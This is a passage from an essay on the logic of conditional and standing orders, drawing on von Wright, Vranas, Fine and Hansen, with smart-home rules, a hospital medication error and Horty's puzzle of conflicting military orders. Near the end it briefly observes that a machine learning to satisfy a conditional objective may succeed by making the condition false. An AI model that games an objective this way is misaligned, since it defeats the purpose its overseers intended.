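In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, Georg Henrik von Wright classifies orders by how many occasions they apply to. He calls "If it starts raining, shut the window immediately" particular because it applies to one occasion, and "Shut the window whenever it starts raining" general because it applies to an unlimited number. *An Analysis of If Sentences from the Standpoint of Communication* points out that some "if" sentences, like "whenever" sentences, generalise over occasions.

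The English jurists William Blackstone and John Austin disagreed about what makes an order a rule. Blackstone thought that a law differs from a particular command because it applies to a whole class of people, but Austin thought the number of occasions mattered more. If a sovereign orders the entire nation to mourn a public calamity, Austin says the order is scarcely a rule, because it calls for specific acts on one occasion. In his view, a master who tells a single servant to rise at a certain hour "till further orders" has laid down a rule. Von Wright sides with Austin about the word "rule", and on that usage the landlord has made a rule even if he has only one tenant.

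Fine distinguishes one-off orders from standing orders in terms of types. In a one-off order, the condition and the action are particular events, such as a particular rain shower and a particular closing of the window. In a standing order, they are types of situation and action, which can occur any number of times.

### Combining the daily verdicts

We can think of a standing order as a long list of one-off orders joined by "and": if it rains on Monday, close the window on Monday, and if it rains on Tuesday, close it on Tuesday, and so on. To get from seven daily verdicts to a weekly one, we need to know when a joined order is satisfied. Vranas gives this rule:

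- The joined order is violated if any part is violated.
- It is satisfied if at least one part is satisfied and no part is violated.
- It is avoided if every part is avoided.

In terms of the pairs (S, V) that he uses for orders, the rule is:

(S, V) & (S′, V′) = ((S ∪ S′) − (V ∪ V′), V ∪ V′)

Here ∪ combines two sets and − removes the second set from the first. So we collect the situations in which either order is satisfied, then remove those in which either is violated.

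One satisfied part is enough to satisfy the whole order. For example, "if it rains, close the window, and if it doesn't rain, close the window" amounts to "close the window", so someone who closes it on a wet day has satisfied the whole order, although the part about dry weather is avoided. Vranas uses an example of this form to reject other rules. The table compares four rules for joining the orders for two days.

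| Rule | Rain both days, window closed both times | Rain one day, window closed; other day dry | Both days dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vranas's rule | Satisfied | Satisfied | Avoided |
| Storer's rule (1946): both parts must be satisfied | Satisfied | Avoided | Avoided |
| "Fusion": let both be satisfied, unless both are avoided | Satisfied | Violated | Avoided |
| "Let neither be violated" | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

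Under all four rules, the tenant violates the joined order if she leaves the window open in the rain on either day. The rules differ on dry days. If we extend Storer's rule to a week, a single dry day prevents the tenant from satisfying the house rule. Fusion is worse, because she would violate the house rule in every week with both wet and dry days, however careful she was. The last rule applies the material reading to several days at once.

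Vranas concedes that examples don't prove his rule correct in general, but the rule gives the result people would expect for standing orders. If it rained at least once during the week, the dry days don't affect whether the order was satisfied or violated that week.

Nobody can write out an order for every future day. Logicians use the quantifier ∀x, "for every x", in place of the list, and Vranas defines a version of it for orders by extending his rule to any number of parts, even infinitely many. Let Ax mean that it rains on day x, and Bx that the window ends up closed on day x. With ~ for "not", the house rule is:

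∀x(Ax → (Bx, ~Bx))

Vranas reads this as "let every A, if there are any, be B". We can work out when it is satisfied in two steps.

1. By his rule for adding a condition, the order for a single day is the pair (Ax & Bx, Ax & ~Bx).
2. By his rule for joining orders, the whole is satisfied if at least one day fits the first half of that pair and no day fits the second half.

So the house rule is satisfied if it rains at least once and the window ends up closed every time, violated if the window stays open on any rainy day, and avoided if it never rains. The material version is "let every A be B", without "if there are any". It orders the tenant to make it true that the window is closed on every rainy day. If it never rains, that is true, so the material version is satisfied.

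### Three weeks of weather

Suppose the tenant's first week is dry. In each of the next two weeks it rains on Tuesday and Friday. She closes the window both times in the second week, but in the third she closes it on Tuesday and forgets on Friday.

| Week | Daily verdicts with avoidance | Whole week with avoidance | Whole week on the material reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | 7 avoided | Avoided | Satisfied |
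| Rain twice, closed twice | 2 satisfied, 5 avoided | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Rain twice, closed once | 1 satisfied, 1 violated, 5 avoided | Violated | Violated |

The two readings differ only for the dry week. After a single wet day, both yield the same verdict on the tenant's whole tenancy. The dispute about avoidance therefore seems less important for standing orders than for one-off orders, because it will nearly always rain at least once if she stays long enough.

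The disagreement returns, and is much larger, when we count satisfied days. In the third week, the material reading gives the tenant six satisfied days out of seven, or 86%. If we leave out the avoided days, she closed the window on one rainy day out of two. A different tenant might never close the window, in a place where it rains on ten days a year. On the material reading, she would satisfy the order for the day on 355 days out of 365, or 97%, without ever doing what the landlord asked.

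A defender of the material reading can agree that one should work out the rate from rainy days only. This is right, but it means separating the days on which she closed the window in the rain from the days on which there was nothing to do, and Dummett called that distinction "void of significance".

### A record for each occasion

The weekly verdict leaves out most of what a landlord would want to know. Suppose that over a hundred rainy days, one tenant forgets to close the window once and another leaves it open every time. Both have violated the order, under Vranas's rule and on the material reading.

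The remedy is to keep a separate verdict for each occasion. The first tenant satisfied the order on 99 occasions and violated it on 1, while the second violated it on all 100. Vranas observes that "if Jupiter is a god, worship him" is an instance of the quantified imperative "if there are any gods, worship all of them". In the same way, "if it rains on Friday, close the window on Friday" is an instance of the house rule, and it has its own status, whatever happened on Tuesday.

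Keeping a record requires deciding what counts as one occasion. Suppose there are three showers in a day, and the window is closed for two of them and open for the third. If each shower is an occasion, the tenant has satisfied the order twice and violated it once, for a score of 67%. If each day is an occasion, she has violated it once and never satisfied it, for a score of 0%. Either way, she has violated the order as a whole. Anyone who compares the records of two people or two machines should first check that occasions are counted the same way in both.

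Sometimes the overall verdict is what matters. Suppose a photographer tells an assistant, "Whenever the corridor light is on, keep the darkroom door shut." If one lapse ruins all the film, it doesn't help that the assistant kept the door shut the other 99 times. How much partial compliance matters depends on the speaker's purpose, so the record has to list each occasion and whether the assistant followed the order. Someone can work out both the score and the overall verdict from that list, but can't work out the score from the verdict alone.

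### Whether a standing order is ever finished

If the landlord gives the one-off order "if it rains this afternoon, close the window", then by evening it has been satisfied, violated or avoided. Rescher built the logic of commands he published in 1966 around termination, his term for a command's being over. He preferred termination to obedience because obedience depends on what someone intended and is hard to analyse. For Rescher, a conditional command terminates automatically if its condition never arises, while a standing order terminates only posthumously.

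If the tenant disobeys the open-ended order about the window on even one wet Friday, she has violated it. But however many Fridays she complies, there may be more rain to come in her lifetime, so until the last occasion has passed, we can say only that she has satisfied the order so far.

The opposite is true of an order to do something on at least one of an unlimited number of occasions, such as "some dry day, paint the window frame". The tenant can satisfy it by painting the frame on any one dry day, but she can't finally violate it while dry days remain. Von Wright wonders whether there are any genuine orders of this kind. His doubt is understandable, since an order with no time limit demands very little.

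In practice, an open-ended house rule ends when the lease runs out or the landlord withdraws the rule. The occasions it covers are then the rainy days between two dates, and the tenant may have satisfied it on all of them. If she did, she satisfied the rule even if the landlord later withdrew it, because withdrawing an order ends the period in which it applies but does not change whether it was satisfied during that period.

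It is harder to explain why a standing order still applies after it has been violated. If the house rule were just a single order covering every rainy day, the first lapse would violate it permanently, and nothing the tenant did later could repair the violation or make it worse. A tenant who forgot to close the window in January could reason that she might as well leave it open until December.

A tenant who violates the order in January is still bound by it in March, because the landlord's interest in a dry floor in March doesn't depend on what happened in January. Each rainy day has its own instance of the order, with its own status. Whether an order is in force is also separate from whether it has been violated. The verdict on the whole order therefore summarises the instances, and the tenant should follow today's instance.

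The darkroom order is an exception. Once the film is ruined, there may be no reason to keep the door shut, and the photographer would probably say so if asked. The order has then lost its purpose, but if there is fresh film in the room the next day, it is as useful as before.

### Starting to rain and being rainy

"Whenever it rains" could refer to the start of the rain or to all the time during which it is raining. The start is an event, which happens at a moment. Its being rainy is a state, which lasts. In *Deontic Logic*, a later chapter of his book, von Wright writes the conditions of orders as transitions between one moment and the next. If p means "it is raining" and T stands for the transition, there are four cases:

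| Transition | What the weather does |
|---|---|
| ~pTp | It starts raining |
| pTp | It goes on raining |
| pT~p | It stops raining |
| ~pT~p | It stays dry |

With p for "it is raining" and q for "the window is open", his notation turns "if it starts raining, shut the window" into O(d(qT~q) / ~pTp). The O means "ought", the d means "do", and the stroke can be read as "on an occasion when". The tenant ought to change the window from open to not open on an occasion when the weather changes from dry to rainy. A landlord who wants the order to apply the whole time it is raining has to add pTp, for continuing rain, after the stroke.

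Orders about states usually require people to keep something a certain way. Von Wright suggests that we can often translate such orders into orders about acts. Under a "smoking prohibited" sign, a smoker must stop and everybody else must not start. Likewise, a tenant ordered to "keep the window closed while it is raining" must close the window if it is open and not open it if it is closed.

Rescher also distinguishes standing orders from what he calls "when-next" commands, which apply only to the next occasion. He concludes that a logic of commands needs a way to represent time, because an operator that only attaches "let it be so" to a statement can't express these differences. They matter even within a single day. Suppose it starts raining at two o'clock and the tenant closes the window at once. At three she opens it for some air. The rain stops at four and starts again at six, and she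 leaves the window open all evening.

| Order | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "When it next rains, close the window" | Satisfied at two o'clock, and then over |
| "Whenever it starts raining, close the window" | Satisfied at two, violated at six |
| "While it is raining, keep the window closed" | Violated from three to four, and again from six |

The landlord might have used the words "if it rains, close the window" for any of the three. His purpose helps show which one he meant. If he wants to keep water off the floor, it isn't enough for the window to be closed for the first hour of a two-hour storm.

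### Deadlines and awkward moments

The verdict for six o'clock holds only if the tenant had a limited time to act. When the first drop falls, the window is still open, but she hasn't violated the order yet. An order triggered by an event therefore needs a deadline, which may be "immediately" or "within five minutes", or may be left to common sense. Without a deadline, she could put off closing the window forever and never violate the order.

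Until the deadline passes, the order for that occasion is pending. Pending need not be a fourth status because, as Vranas points out, an order is satisfied, violated or avoided once and for all, even though at some times nothing has yet made it any of these.

An order with a long deadline can still apply on only one occasion. In one of von Wright's examples, a country asks a foreigner to report to the police within a week of arriving. The foreigner can go at any time that week, but von Wright counts the whole week as one occasion made up of many shorter ones. An order to file a tax return once a year applies on many occasions, because each year is a new occasion and filing in one year doesn't satisfy the order for the next.

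A tenant is told, "Whenever it starts raining, close the window within five minutes," and the rain stops while she is on her way to the window. On a strict reading she must still close it, because it did start raining. Most people would turn back, and the sensible interpretation is that the order applies only if the rain lasts long enough for her to act on it. A two-minute shower doesn't meet that condition, so the order is avoided.

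If it is already raining when the landlord gives the order, an order about the start of rain requires nothing until the next shower, while an order about the state of the weather applies at once. *Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic*, a history of the subject from 1951 to 1981, distinguishes the time at which someone speaks, the time at which a person is under an obligation and the time of the action she ought to do. The landlord speaks at three, during a storm that began at two. If he means the state, the tenant is under an obligation from three and should act a minute later. If he means the start, she may have nothing to do for a week. The grammar gives the second reading some support, but a tenant who followed it during this storm would probably get a wet floor.

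The window may already be closed when the rain starts. The tables so far have treated that as satisfying the order, because the window ends up closed. Von Wright would disagree. He says we understand an order to shut a window to apply when the window is open. Every order has a condition of this sort, because nobody can do a thing without an opportunity to do it. The order about rain has a second condition, which is that it rains. If the window is already closed when the rain starts, the first condition fails and the order doesn't apply.

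So a tenant who keeps the window closed all winter has either satisfied the order on every occasion or neither satisfied nor violated it on any. The disagreement arises because "close" can mean performing an act or bringing about a result. Vranas discusses a similar case in which someone shouts "get out!" at a person who is already leaving for his own reasons. The words could express an order that he get out, which is satisfied, or an order that he get out because he was told to, which isn't. Similarly, the landlord could be asking for a closed window or for an act of closing. A landlord worried about his floor wants the window closed, and should count the order as satisfied all winter.

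Fine considers an extreme version, the order "go to the meeting if you go", where the prescribed action is already part of the situation in which the order applies. He considers banning such orders as badly formed but allows them, since they require nothing more of the person and allowing them simplifies his logic. A rainy day when the window is already closed can be treated similarly, since the tenant has nothing further to do and the result the landlord asked for already holds.

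### Rules for home devices

People rarely need to spell all this out for one another, because the hearer can guess the purpose. Leaving it unsaid becomes a practical problem when someone writes a rule for a device that acts only on the words. Services such as IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", let people with no programming experience connect a trigger to an action in their homes. *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the example "If 'it is past 6pm' then 'turn the light on'". The trigger describes a state that lasts all evening, but the action is instantaneous. Someone who switches the light off at eight and goes to bed would be annoyed if the device switched it on again, even though it is still past six.

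*Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023) describes a 2015 study in which Huang and Cakmak found that users often confused events with states. A plain "if this, then that" form also left users unsure exactly when a trigger would occur. Huang and Cakmak recommended that designers label the two kinds of trigger, use "when" or "if" for events and "while" or "as long as" for states, and choose matching verbs, such as "turns" for an event and "am currently" for a state.

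The confusion matters more when a rule has two triggers. Two events almost never happen at the same instant, so a rule that requires it to start raining at the very moment the last person leaves the house would hardly ever run. It makes better sense to combine one event with one or more states, as in "when it starts raining while nobody is at home, close the window". Ur and colleagues, whose work Andrao and colleagues also summarise, examined 1,590 rules for smart homes. One trigger and one action were enough for 77.9% of the behaviours, but 16.9% needed more than one trigger.

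Andrao and colleagues tested how people word such rules. They recruited twelve Italian speakers who had never programmed, but lost one person's data to a recording fault. Each participant worked through 24 everyday scenarios, half of which called for a rule about an event and half for a rule about a state. In one pair of scenarios about rain, the action was "close the window immediately" to keep water out of the house, and "keep the umbrella open" to keep clothes dry. Participants completed each rule by choosing one of five conjunctions ("as soon as", "when", "if", "while" or "as long as") and one of three verb forms ("it rains", "it is raining" or "it starts to rain"). They then chose whether to put the trigger or the action first, and explained their choices aloud as they went.

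To participants, "as soon as" clearly suggested an instant and "while" a stretch of time, but "if" and "when", the words people use most, were ambiguous. Rules were usually easier to understand when the trigger came first, although participants sometimes preferred to start with the action because it was the main point of the rule.

The result for "when" doesn't fit well with Huang and Cakmak's advice to use it for events. Andrao and colleagues mention other experiments in which using "when" for events and "while" for states did help people tell the two apart. Perhaps "when" is clear only if "while" is there for contrast. Most single rules would lack that contrast, so "as soon as" looks like the safer choice for an event.

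This was a small, exploratory study, and its results are preliminary. The scenarios also gave participants a strong hint, because "immediately" goes naturally with an event and "keep" goes naturally with a state. We therefore can't tell how they would have understood a bare "if it rains, close the window". A better test would show people the bare rule, describe an afternoon like the one with two showers, and ask at which moments the device should act.

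### Who judges whether the condition holds

A device acts on its rain sensor's signal, and a tenant acts on what she has noticed. On Fine's objective reading, the order depends on the weather, while on his subjective reading it depends on what the tenant is aware of. The choice between these readings affects one verdict over a single afternoon, but over a year it can change the whole record of when the order was satisfied or violated.

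Suppose it rains on forty days, and the tenant notices on thirty of them and closes the window each time. On the objective reading, she has satisfied the order thirty times and violated it ten times. On the subjective reading, only the thirty days when she noticed the rain count, and she satisfied the order on all of them. The subjective count is a fairer measure of whether she is conscientious, but it leaves out the ten days when the floor got wet.

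The subjective reading, on which only noticed rain counts, also lets a tenant avoid triggering the order by drawing the curtains and putting on headphones. This resembles preventing the condition, except that it still rains. A landlord who gives a standing order normally relies on the tenant to pay some attention to the weather, so the order about the window comes with an unstated order to check now and then. How much checking is reasonable depends on what is at stake and how easy it is to look outside.

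The tenant may also hear a neighbour's sprinkler, mistake it for rain and close the window on a dry day. Objectively, the order was avoided. If the order's status depends on what she believes, she satisfied it. If it depends on what she knows, the order was avoided, since nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't. Fine compares the use of a conditional order to the principle that a probability should rest on all the relevant evidence. If the tenant hears water but knows that the neighbour waters his lawn at five, she should consider both facts before deciding whether to close the window.

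In hospitals, the person who acts on an order is often not the person who judges whether its condition is met. In *A deadly chain reaction, on one condition*, Michota describes a 60-year-old woman admitted to hospital with failing kidneys. Her doctors arranged for the interventional radiology team ("IR") to do a kidney biopsy. To prevent blood clots, the admitting doctor also ordered 30 mg of the blood thinner Lovenox every day after the biopsy, "only when OK with IR".

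Whoever copied the order into the nurses' medication record left out the condition. The radiologists had noticed a small bleed straight after the procedure, but nobody asked them about the drug. A nurse gave the first dose at eight that evening. By morning the patient had bled heavily around the kidney. Transfusions stabilised her, but two days later she had a heart attack, and because of the recent bleeding her doctors didn't think she could tolerate the usual drugs for it. She later died, and her family sued. The hospital settled early, and a jury found in favour of the doctor who wrote the order.

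There were two orders. The nurse received "give 30 mg daily" and satisfied it. The doctor's order was different because it said "only when". If the doctor had written "when IR agrees, give Lovenox", giving the drug without agreement would not have violated the order, just as closing the window on a dry day was no violation. "Only when" adds a prohibition on giving the drug without agreement. The hospital's staff collectively violated that prohibition, although the nurse had never seen it.

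The doctor argued that the patient would never have received the drug if people had followed her order. That assumes the radiologists would have refused, which is likely given the bleed they had seen, but nobody asked them. Even when copied correctly, the order named the people who were to judge the condition but not the person who was to ask them. Unlike rain, which anyone near a window can notice, a colleague's approval usually has to be requested. It was also unclear whether one approval would cover every daily dose or whether someone had to ask again each day.

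Michota, a hospital doctor, thinks the order was reasonable as written. He notes that hospital doctors write conditional orders every day, and that every "PRN" order, meaning one to give a treatment as needed, is conditional and relies on the nurse's judgment. A PRN order for a painkiller is a standing order in which the nurse both judges whether the condition is met and acts on it. Orders like the one for Lovenox instead have a nurse relay information between two groups of doctors, often so that the doctors don't have to talk to each other directly. Michota thinks the chain of events might not have started if the doctor hadn't written a conditional order. She could have waited until after the biopsy, spoken to the radiologists herself, and then either prescribed the drug without a condition or not prescribed it.

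## Exceptions, fallback orders and conflicts among standing orders

The doctor who ordered Lovenox wrote down when not to give it. People usually leave such limits unstated. Someone who says "if it rains, take an umbrella" probably isn't thinking of a gale, in which an umbrella is useless. If you leave yours at home in a rainy gale, it is unclear whether you have violated the order.

### Unstated exceptions

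Fine distinguishes two readings of the umbrella order. On the indefeasible reading, the order applies whenever it rains, so it implies "if it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella". This is an instance of antecedent strengthening, the inference from "if A, do B" to "if A and C, do B" for any C. On the defeasible reading, the inference can fail. Fine suggests that the speaker then means something like "if it rains and there are no countervailing circumstances, take an umbrella". The speaker is saying what to do if there are no such circumstances, without claiming that there will be none.

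If we treat the missing words as part of the condition, the two readings give different verdicts in a rainy gale:

| Reading | You take the umbrella | You leave it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Indefeasible | Satisfied | Violated |
| Defeasible | Avoided | Avoided |

Suppose it rains on forty days, five of them with a gale, and you take your umbrella on the other thirty-five. You have violated the order five times on the indefeasible reading, though with a good excuse each time, and not at all on the defeasible reading.

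The defeasible reading is closer to what people usually mean, but it makes violations harder to prove, because anyone who disobeys can claim that something counted against obeying. It helps to ask whether the circumstance defeats the point of the order. A gale does so by making the umbrella useless, but not feeling like carrying it doesn't.

The speaker could try to avoid the problem by giving several indefeasible orders, one for each kind of rain in which an umbrella is useful. Fine thinks this is sometimes possible, but usually nobody can list all the suitable circumstances in advance.

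He also thinks the defeasible reading fits well with the subjective one, on which the order depends on what you know. If you know only that it is raining, you should take the umbrella. If you then hear the wind, you no longer have to. On the subjective reading, you still violate the order if you ignore it out of laziness during a gale you haven't noticed.

Sometimes the speaker does state the exception in a separate order, such as "if it rains in a gale, leave the umbrella at home". On the indefeasible reading, this contradicts the general order whenever there is a rainy gale, but on the defeasible reading, it can simply specify when the general order doesn't apply.

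*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a method, published by Lehmann in 1995, that ranks situations by how normal they are and so shows which of two rules is the exception. For example, the generalisations "when it rains, people normally take umbrellas" and "when it rains in a gale, people normally leave them at home" can't both be true in a rainy gale if we read them as material conditionals. They can both be true in ordinary rain, so the method treats the gale as exceptional and gives more weight to the generalisation about it. A rainy gale in which people take umbrellas therefore counts as less normal than one in which they don't.

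Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, warns against automatically applying the same test to orders and letting the more specific one win, because the orders may come from different people. Lawyers let specific rules override general ones, but they also have principles that favour later rules and rules from a higher authority. If your employer bans umbrellas from the shop floor, a colleague can't create an exception by giving you a more specific order.

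### Orders for when another order has failed

In "Don't smoke, but if you do, smoke little", the second part is a fallback order, because it applies only if you violate "don't smoke". Unlike an exception, it doesn't permit light smoking.

A host who says "if you spill something, wipe it up" would also prefer that nobody spill anything, but she hasn't ordered anyone not to. Here the speaker has ordered you not to smoke, so you obey that order by preventing the condition of the fallback order.

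| What you do | "Don't smoke" | "If you smoke, smoke little" | Both orders joined, by Vranas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't smoke | Satisfied | Avoided | Satisfied |
| Smoke little | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Smoke a lot | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The light smoker does what the fallback order requires, but she still violates "don't smoke". The last column matches the "don't smoke" column, so the fallback has no effect on the verdicts once the orders are joined. Vranas notes the same result for "kiss me, and if you don't kiss me, hug me", which in his model amounts to "kiss me".

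Vranas's model can't rank violations, so it can't show that the speaker would rather you smoked a little than a lot. He calls orders that include such a ranking "thick" and leaves them out of his theory.

One remedy is to judge the two orders separately, just as we judge each occasion of a standing order separately. The light smoker then has one violation and the heavy smoker has two. This works here, but counting violations won't always match the speaker's ranking, since one serious violation can be worse than two minor ones.

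Fallback orders also caused trouble for the logic of obligation. The philosopher van Fraassen (1972) discusses the duty to make restitution if you steal, which arises only when you have violated the duty not to steal. He considers two ways of writing such a duty in the standard logic of the time, and both fail. The smoking example shows why:

- We could say that you ought to make the material conditional "if you smoke, you smoke little" true. But this follows from the duty not to smoke, and so does a duty to make "if you smoke, you smoke a lot" true. Not smoking makes both conditionals true.
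- We could say that if you smoke, then you ought to smoke little. But smoking little is a way of smoking, so the duty not to smoke implies that you ought not to smoke little. Once you smoke, you both ought and ought not to smoke little, which the standard logic treats as a contradiction.

James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer has the same source. Someone tells a criminal friend to kill his rival gently if he kills her. Killing gently includes killing, so the order seems to include an order to kill her if he kills her. Fine accepts this consequence as harmless, because "kill her if you kill her" requires nothing further of the friend once he is killing her. Fine calls this response an evasion of the puzzle and doesn't claim that it captures how people ordinarily understand such orders.

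A fallback and an exception can be hard to tell apart by their wording. Hansen discusses an example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot with three rules: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the owner has a dog, there must be a white fence. An owner without a dog who puts up a white fence has broken the ban but followed the fallback. If her neighbour has a dog and puts up the same fence, he is following an exception and has done nothing wrong. Someone keeping a record of violations therefore has to know whether each "if" introduces a fallback or an exception.

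### Conflicts you can and can't prevent

A person with several standing orders may be unable to follow them all. Vranas calls a set of orders inconsistent only if at least one of them must be violated whatever happens. He shows that it would be too strict to require that someone could satisfy them all. For example, "marry him if he loves you" and "don't marry him if he doesn't" are clear advice together, although nobody can satisfy both on the same occasion because only one of the conditions can hold.

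By this test, "if you hug me, kiss me" is consistent with "if you hug me, don't kiss me", because someone who doesn't hug the speaker violates neither. Vranas imagines an exam with these instructions:

- Choose three questions out of five.
- If your choice includes questions 1 and 2, it must also include question 3.
- If your choice includes questions 1 and 2, it must not include question 3.

The instructions are badly written but not contradictory, since a student can follow them as long as she doesn't answer both questions 1 and 2. Of the ten ways to choose three questions, only three include both, so she still has seven choices.

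Vranas argues that the two hugging orders, the first requiring a kiss if you hug the speaker and the second forbidding one, are consistent, though people who share Charlow's view of the air-conditioning orders will still find them inconsistent. His argument relies on the principle that adding orders can't remove an inconsistency. Suppose we add "if you don't hug me, kiss me". Together with the first order, this amounts to "kiss me", and you can follow both that and the second order by kissing the speaker without a hug. The larger set is therefore consistent, so the original pair must be too.

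Someone who hugs the speaker can't obey both "kiss me" and "if you hug me, don't kiss me", but most people would understand these orders as a request for a kiss without a hug. That person can't obey the larger set either. Anyone who concludes from this that the larger set is also inconsistent would have to explain why splitting "kiss me" into two conditional orders creates a contradiction.

Now replace the hug with rain: "if it rains, kiss me" and "if it rains, don't kiss me". These orders are also consistent by Vranas's definition, because it might stay dry. But you can't keep it dry, so you can't make sure that you violate neither. Vranas distinguishes the two pairs as follows:

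- A consistent set is controllably consistent if you have the power to bring about something that guarantees you violate none of the orders.
- It is uncontrollably inconsistent if something you have no power to prevent would guarantee that you violate at least one.

You can guarantee that you won't violate either of the hugging orders by not hugging the speaker. You can't guarantee this for the rain orders, although you may be lucky and it may not rain. But standing orders stay in force, and it will almost certainly rain eventually, so a landlord who gives a tenant two conflicting standing orders about rain makes it almost certain that she will violate one of them.

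Such conflicts are easy to miss when the orders have different conditions. Hansen lists an example from von Wright in which one order is to close the window and another is not to close it, each under its own condition. If the first applies when it rains and the second when the sun shines, a tenant can follow both orders for months, until it rains while the sun is out.

Avoiding the condition of one order can also mean disobeying another. In another of Hansen's examples, a professor tells a student to have a written paper ready the next time he sees her. He has no paper and won't have one, so he can avoid violating her order only by staying away. But his mother, who is worried about his PhD, wants him to see the professor. Hansen thinks it is up to the student which order matters more.

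The mother's order requires the student to make the condition of the professor's order true. In the same way, if "hug me" were added to the two hugging orders, no one could follow all three, because staying away from the speaker would no longer avoid the conflict.

### When the orders have ranks

If every option violates something, it seems natural to violate the least important order. This is harder than it sounds when following one order triggers another. Hansen approaches the problem with definitions that depend on which facts we take as given:

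- An order is triggered if the facts imply that its condition holds.
- It is satisfied if the facts imply that its condition holds and that what it requires happens.
- It is violated if the facts imply that its condition holds and that what it requires doesn't happen.
- A set of orders is obeyable if the facts leave open some outcome in which nobody violates any of them.

If we are given only that it is raining, the order to close the window is triggered but neither satisfied nor violated, because that fact alone doesn't settle whether the window gets closed. The "neither" category therefore includes pending orders as well as avoided ones.

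The definitions work well for fallback orders. If you are smoking, you can no longer obey "don't smoke", but you can still obey "if you smoke, smoke little". So you should smoke little, though you have still violated "don't smoke".

Hansen then discusses philosopher John Horty's puzzle about a soldier, Corporal O'Reilly. It is winter, and three officers have given him standing orders. The Captain, who hates the cold, has told him to turn the heat on during the winter. The Major, who wants to save energy, has told him to keep the window closed during the winter. The Colonel, who doesn't like to be too warm, has told him to open the window whenever the heat is on. A colonel outranks a major, who outranks a captain.

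| Heat and window | Captain's order | Major's order | Colonel's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, open | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| On, closed | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Off, closed | Violated | Satisfied | Avoided |
| Off, open | Violated | Violated | Avoided |

O'Reilly has to violate at least one order. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares three methods for choosing which to violate, and each gives a different answer.

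Under the method called Greedy, O'Reilly repeatedly picks the highest-ranked triggered order that fits with his decisions so far. The heat is off, so at first only the Major's and the Captain's orders are triggered. He takes the Major's first and decides to keep the window closed, then takes the Captain's and decides to turn on the heat. That triggers the Colonel's order, but he has already decided about the window, so he violates the order of the highest-ranking officer.

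Under the Reduction method, O'Reilly starts by guessing the outcome. He finds every order that would be triggered in that outcome, drops their conditions, and applies them from the highest rank down. The guess is acceptable only if the result matches it. Suppose he guesses that the heat will be on and the window open. All three orders are triggered in that outcome. The Colonel's order requires an open window, the Major's conflicts with it and is dropped, and the Captain's requires the heat to be on, so the result matches the guess. If he guesses that the heat will be on and the window closed, the guess fails because the Colonel's order is applied first and requires an open window. Under Reduction, he therefore violates the Major's order.

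In Hansen's own method, which Liao and colleagues call Optimization, O'Reilly goes through all the orders by rank, including those not yet triggered. He keeps each order that he can obey together with those he has already kept. He can keep the Colonel's and the Major's, since he violates neither if the window is closed and the heat is off. Adding the Captain's would make a violation certain, so he drops it.

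| Method | What O'Reilly does | Whose order he violates |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heat on, window closed | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Heat on, window open | The Major's |
| Optimization | Heat off, window closed | The Captain's |

Greedy's answer is the hardest to defend. The choice between the other two is less obvious, and Horty argues for opening the window with the heat on. He supposes that O'Reilly will face a court-martial for disobeying an order unless obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. With the heat on, keeping the window closed would disobey the Colonel, so O'Reilly has an excuse for disobeying the Major.

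Hansen replies that this is true only after O'Reilly has turned on the heat. Before that, O'Reilly can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. Obeying the Captain then forces him to disobey a more senior officer. O'Reilly could also use Horty's excuse to justify leaving the heat off, because turning it on would force him to disobey either the Major or the Colonel. The principle therefore doesn't clearly support Horty's own solution.

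Another of Hansen's arguments against Reduction is more persuasive. If the Captain had said nothing, O'Reilly would plainly have to keep the window closed. Under Reduction, the Captain's order frees him from the Major's, and it is hard to see why an order from a lower-ranking officer should have that effect.

Reduction can also fail to give any answer. Suppose your doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends want you to go out without one, and your aunt wants a letter, in descending order of importance. If you guess that you will go out without a scarf, the doctor's order is triggered and rules out your friends' request, so nothing requires you to go out. If you guess that you won't go out, the doctor's order isn't triggered, so your friends' request requires you to go out without a scarf. No guess leads back to itself, so the method gives no result, not even that you should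 write to your aunt. On Hansen's method, you ignore your friends and write the letter.

Hansen gives an everyday example with the same structure as the O'Reilly puzzle. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend tells you to do the driving if you go to the party, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink with him if you go. You rank them in that order, and you go. Under Greedy, you drink and drive. Under Reduction, you drink and leave your friend without a driver. Under Hansen's method, you drive and turn down the drink, which nearly everyone would recommend.

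His method assumes that you can obey a conditional order by making sure it is never triggered. If someone tells him to visit in case he goes to Luxembourg next month, he says, he can stay at home all month and do nothing wrong. That is fine for a visit, but the test alone would also count a nurse who killed the patient as obeying the order about the dressing. Anyone using the method must therefore add the duty not to kill to the list and rank it at the top. The same goes for any other unstated ban on preventing a condition.

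Part of the disagreement may be about what the Colonel ordered. Perhaps he only meant "don't have the heat on with the window closed", which is an unconditional order to make a material conditional true. If so, Hansen points out, all the methods give the same answer, and O'Reilly should leave the heat off and the window closed. To test whether an order is of this kind, Hansen suggests asking whether making the condition false would count as satisfying it, and whether the speaker would accept its contrapositive, here "if the window is closed, turn the heat off". A Colonel who only wants to avoid being too warm would probably say yes to both.

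## Conditional orders as specifications and objectives for machines

O'Reilly could ask the Colonel whether turning the heat off would do, but a machine usually can't ask, so whoever gives it a conditional order has to decide in advance how to treat cases where the condition is false. Engineers mostly write such orders with the material conditional, which counts a false condition as success. This is a nuisance when they only check a finished design against the order. It is a bigger problem when software searches for a program that meets the order, or when a machine learns to score well on it, because the easiest way to succeed may be to make the condition false.

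### Checking a design against a standing order

Engineers often write standing orders for machines in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. A textbook example is the requirement that a response eventually follows every request:

G(r → F c)

In the formula G(r → F c), let r mean that someone calls a lift to the third floor and c that it arrives there. G means "at every moment", F means "now or later", and the arrow is the material conditional. The formula is true if, at every moment, either nobody is calling the lift to the third floor or it arrives there then or later.

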